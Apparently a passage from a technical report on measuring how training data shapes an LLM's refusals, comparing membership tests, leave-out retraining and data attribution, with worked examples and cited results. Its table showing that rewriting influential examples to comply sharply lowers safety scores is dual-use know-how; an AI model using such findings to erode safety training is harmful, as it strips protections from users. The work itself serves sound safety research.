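$$\log\Lambda=\frac{(0.015-0.02)^2-(0.015-0.02)^2}{2\times 0.01^2}=0,\qquad \Lambda=1$$

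The two curves are identical, so the ratio is 1 whatever the target's loss, and the score doesn't change the odds of membership. Training more shadow models would only measure the same curve more precisely. This is realistic because Zhang and colleagues found that models learned to give a fixed refusal to held-out harmful prompts about as reliably as to training prompts. If the other examples are near copies of the request, the model has memorised the refusal, but the score is still uninformative.

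Averaging the loss over a whole answer can also hide a large change in behaviour. For example, training on a request might raise the probability of "Sorry", the first token of a 20-token refusal, from 10% to 95%. If the other 19 tokens are nearly certain once the refusal has begun, the average loss falls only from about 0.12 to 0.003. Ordinary variation in the other tokens could obscure that difference. A tester can avoid this by scoring the opening tokens separately.

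*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (Jawad, Xiao and Wu, 2026) describes an attack that, like Min-K%, focuses on hard-to-predict tokens, which are more common in an explanation than in a stock refusal. Kim and Kim found that most refusals in a sample of a common safety dataset open with a stock phrase and continue with an explanation. Scoring only the explanation might improve detection, but the score would measure the model's memory of the explanation, not its decision to refuse.

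When developers mask the prompt or use reinforcement learning, a model could also learn to refuse a particular prompt without leaving much for a membership test to detect.

### Low scores without harm avoidance

If models that never trained on a request refuse it just as often as models that did, the refusal doesn't depend on that one example. The argument from low scores is sound to that extent, but a low score can also have several other explanations.

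| Reason for the low score | Does the refusal depend on harm? |
|---|---|
| The shadow models also trained on near copies of the request | Not necessarily |
| The model learned a refusal template from many examples | No |
| The model already refused the request before safety training | Unknown |
| The attack is weak, or training left little trace in the text | Unknown |
| The model has learned to avoid harm | Yes |

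A low membership score can't show whether a model has learned a refusal template or learned to avoid harm, because we would expect a low score in either case. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) gives an example of a refusal that carries over to new prompts but depends on a particular word. The study fine-tuned image generators to refuse requests for pictures of feet, which stood in for unsafe content. The models refused most prompts that contained the word "feet" and never refused safe ones. Only one of the models ever refused prompts that used "secondary balance units", a rare expression for feet. The study did not measure membership, but if many training prompts used the word "feet", leaving out any one of them would probably have made little difference to the refusals.

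A low score can also result from a weak attack. Attacks without shadow models performed poorly on OLMo-Detect's matched texts, so a low score from one of them is poor evidence about what the model learned. An auditor who took every low score as a sign of generalisation would favour models tested with weaker attacks.

### From a fixed answer to sampled answers

*Safety Offset Learning* provides the best evidence that loss on a fixed refusal predicts what a model writes. As the average loss on refusals fell from 1.19 to 0.89, 0.58 and 0.26, the share of answers that were refusals rose from 6% to 18%, 49% and 88%. The researchers treat the loss only as a proxy for refusal, and they counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which makes the two measures more likely to agree.

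The relationship is weaker for a single example, because training can make one exact refusal much more likely without changing how often the model refuses. Conversely, in Dai and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, membership changed the model's success rate but had no detectable effect on the loss.

A short fixed phrase covers more answers than a complete refusal does, but not all of them. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used the probability of "I can't" as their measure and estimate that the phrase covers about 88% of refusals. Training a model to explain the danger instead would lower this probability but might leave the model just as safe.

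### Leaving out a prompt, a category or all safety data

A tester can avoid these problems by keeping the comparison between shadow models and replacing the score with a refusal rate. The shadow models also need to leave out more than single examples. For one request, the procedure would be:

1. Fine-tune several models on all the data, each with a different random seed.
2. Do the same without the request.
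3. Do the same without any safety examples from its harm category.
4. Do the same without any safety data, keeping the general instructions.
5. Have every model answer the request and a set of harmless look-alikes many times, and score all the answers with the same judge.

The table gives an invented example for a burglary request.

| Fine-tuning data | Request refused | Harmless look-alikes refused |
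|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98% | 30% |
| Without the request | 96% | 30% |
| Without any burglary examples | 60% | 12% |
| Without any safety data | 20% | 4% |

Of the 98%, 2 percentage points come from the request itself, 36 from the rest of its category, 40 from other safety data, and 20 from the base model. The 20 points also include any effect of the general instructions. A membership test would have covered only the 2 points from the request itself.

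Refusals of harmless look-alikes help show what the model learned from each part of the data. The burglary examples raised refusals of the harmful request by 36 points and of harmless look-alikes by 18, so what the model learned from them works partly like a template. The other safety data raised refusals of the harmful request by 40 points and of look-alikes by 8, so what the model learned from that data is closer to harm avoidance.

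Some of the 36 points could come from near copies of the request, and that effect would count as memorisation. Training another set of models without the request or its near copies would measure how many. If those models refused 65% of the time, near copies would account for 31 of the 36 points and different burglary requests for the other 5. Finding all the near copies is difficult, as the republished news articles showed, so the tester should search for paraphrases as well as shared wording.

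*Tulu 3* (2024) reports an experiment of this kind at the broadest level, in which its developers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model with and without their safety datasets. Without them, the average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed about the same. The remaining 74.7 may not come from the pretrained model alone, because general fine-tuning data often includes answers written by other chat models, and some of those may be refusals.

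The same developers found that harmless contrast prompts in the safety data helped prevent over-refusal. Anyone who removes a harm category must therefore decide whether to remove its contrast prompts too. Keeping them without the harmful examples may teach the model to answer everything in that category. Removing both avoids this, but also removes what the model learned about the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts.

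Large developers can run controlled comparisons of this type. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* compares two versions of a model that OpenAI trained with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, changing only the method of safety training. An omission experiment would change the data instead and train each version with several seeds.

### Cost and training noise

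*Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes having to retrain models under the target's conditions as the main obstacle to routine audits with reference models. *Tulu 3* reports that fine-tuning its final 8-billion-parameter model took 192 GPU-hours (32 GPUs for 6 hours), and that the 70-billion-parameter model took 3,200. Fine-tuning on four versions of the data with ten seeds each would therefore take 7,680 GPU-hours for the smaller model and 128,000 for the larger one, before any preference training or reinforcement learning.

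Most of these models can be reused for every request in the category. Only the runs that leave out a single request have to be repeated for each request, and their results are also the hardest to interpret. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that random variation between training runs often outweighs the effect of removing one example. To measure that effect for 50 examples, *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs, even though the model was the smallest GPT-2 and the training set had only 1,024 short texts.

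Safety scores can vary a good deal from run to run. The most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned several times on the same data with the same settings. Its harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

Testing more prompts doesn't remove this noise. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that all the measurements on one model share the randomness of its training run. If true refusal rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of τ, and the tester samples *n* answers from each of *R* models, the standard error of the average refusal rate *p* is

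$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{R}+\frac{p(1-p)}{nR}}$$

Suppose τ is 3 percentage points and the tester samples 100 answers from each of ten models per version. The 2-point effect of the burglary request then has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the tester can't distinguish it from zero. The 36-point effect of the category has a standard error of about 2 points, so the tester can easily detect it. Reducing the standard error for the burglary request to half a point would take about 95 models per version, or 72 if each model gave an unlimited number of answers.

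Using the same random seed for each version of the model can reduce the noise. *LoRIF* used the same starting weights and data order for the complete model and the models trained without one example. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that independent seeds can also work if the tester averages over enough of them, but that with too few seeds, the effects of removing different single examples are almost impossible to tell apart.

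### Order of removal and judging errors

The contributions in the burglary example also depend on the order in which the tester removes the data. In the original order, the burglary examples, including the request, accounted for 38 points and the other safety data for 40. Suppose that models trained on the burglary examples and no other safety data refused the request 90% of the time. Removing the other safety data first would then lower the refusal rate by only 8 points, from 98% to 90%, and removing the burglary examples next would lower it by 70, to 20%. Averaging the two orders gives 54 points for the burglary examples and 24 for the other data.

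Different kinds of safety data can overlap in their effects. López-Ávila and colleagues found that training on political requests alone made a model refuse many other kinds of harm. Liu, Liu and colleagues studied the same problem on a smaller scale by training models with and without an exact example and its near copies, in all four combinations. In an image classifier, the effect of the exact example was 1.34 standard deviations without near copies and 0.10 with them. Reporting the result for every combination is clearer than assigning each part of the data a single share of the effect.

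If the target went through reinforcement learning, the tester should repeat that stage as well. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that when a model's behaviour affects the data it later trains on, removing an example also changes the later data. A model that begins reinforcement learning with fewer refusals will write different answers and receive different rewards.

Judging errors may not cancel out. A judge that recognises 95% of refusals and mistakes 5% of other answers for refusals would measure the category's 36-point effect as about 32 points. But models that trained on no burglary refusals might decline in less familiar words. If the judge recognised only 80% of their refusals, it would measure the effect as 41 points. The tester should therefore check answers from every version by hand, and record harmful help as well as refusals.

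### Data attribution for refusals

Data attribution methods estimate which training examples are responsible for a model's behaviour without retraining the model for each example. Unlike membership tests, they usually start from known training data. Habibi and colleagues applied data attribution to refusals in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and 100 harmless requests paired with helpful answers.

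Their method first breaks the model's internal activity into features, such as one that responds to requests for violent scenes. It selects 75 features that differ between harmful and harmless prompts and fits a linear model that predicts the log-probability of "I can't" from them. It then simulates one training step on each pair and calculates how the linear model's weights *W* would change:

$$\Delta W_i = W(\theta+\delta\theta_i)-W(\theta),\qquad \text{score}_i=\sum_j \Delta W_{i,j}\,W_j$$

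Here θ stands for the language model's parameters, δθ*ᵢ* for the change in them from one step on pair *i*, and *j* for a feature. A positive score means the pair would strengthen the existing pattern of refusals.

The changes to individual features are more informative than the total. Training on a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as expected. It also strengthened the link between refusal and features for religious groups and everyday trivia questions. Training on a refusal to answer a question about sex had its strongest effect on a feature for ordinary requests for information. These side effects resemble the refusal triggers that Xue and colleagues found, and a membership score would not detect them.

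Habibi and colleagues then fine-tuned the model with and without pairs that seemed to affect the wrong features. The original model refused 74 of 100 harmful prompts and 4 of 100 harmless ones. After training on all 200 pairs, it refused 97 and 38. When they left out the pairs that a human reviewer had picked from the flagged ones, it refused 96 and 28, which is less over-refusal but still far more than in the original model.

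Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that this test used one seed and did not compare the result with that of removing pairs at random. The linear model was also only 64% to 70% accurate at predicting refusals, and on the mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts its accuracy was less than 2 percentage points higher than that of always guessing the more common outcome. More fundamentally, the method estimates what one more training step would do to a model that already refuses many requests, not what the model would do if it had never trained on a given pair.

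The difference matters in practice. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to find the fine-tuning examples that should most strengthen refusal in OLMo 2 7B. They then deleted these examples or rewrote their answers, and retrained the model. For comparison, they did the same with random examples. By default they changed 2.5% of the data. Higher scores are better on all three tests in the table.

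| Change to the fine-tuning data | WildJailbreak, harmful | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 84.1 | 51.6 |
| Influential examples deleted | 78.4 | 82.5 | 47.2 |
| Random examples deleted | 76.3 | 80.6 | 60.0 |
| Influential answers rewritten as refusals | 88.0 | 85.9 | 25.2 |
| Random answers rewritten as refusals | 79.5 | 84.4 | 50.4 |
| Influential answers rewritten to comply | 33.4 | 41.6 | 25.2 |
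| Random answers rewritten to comply | 34.6 | 63.1 | 44.4 |

Deleting the supposedly most helpful examples hardly affected safety, and deleting random ones lowered the two harmful-prompt scores slightly more. Rewriting the influential answers as refusals improved safety but halved the XSTest score, because the model refused more harmless prompts. Rewriting examples can therefore change a model's behaviour substantially even if deleting them does almost nothing. One likely reason is that the remaining data teaches the same refusals, which would also give each of these examples a low membership score.

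Attribution is still useful for deciding what to leave out, because it is much faster than retraining. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, compared the gradients of training examples with those of unsafe answers. They processed all 939,343 examples in a fine-tuning set in about an hour on eight graphics processors, roughly a twenty-fourth of the processor time for one fine-tuning run of the smaller *Tulu 3* model. Their method ranks examples but does not predict the effect of removing them, so they removed the 20% most closely aligned with unsafe answers and retrained. This reduced the success of one type of jailbreak by up to 22%. A developer studying refusals could use a similar ranking to find groups of related examples, then train models without each group to measure its effect.
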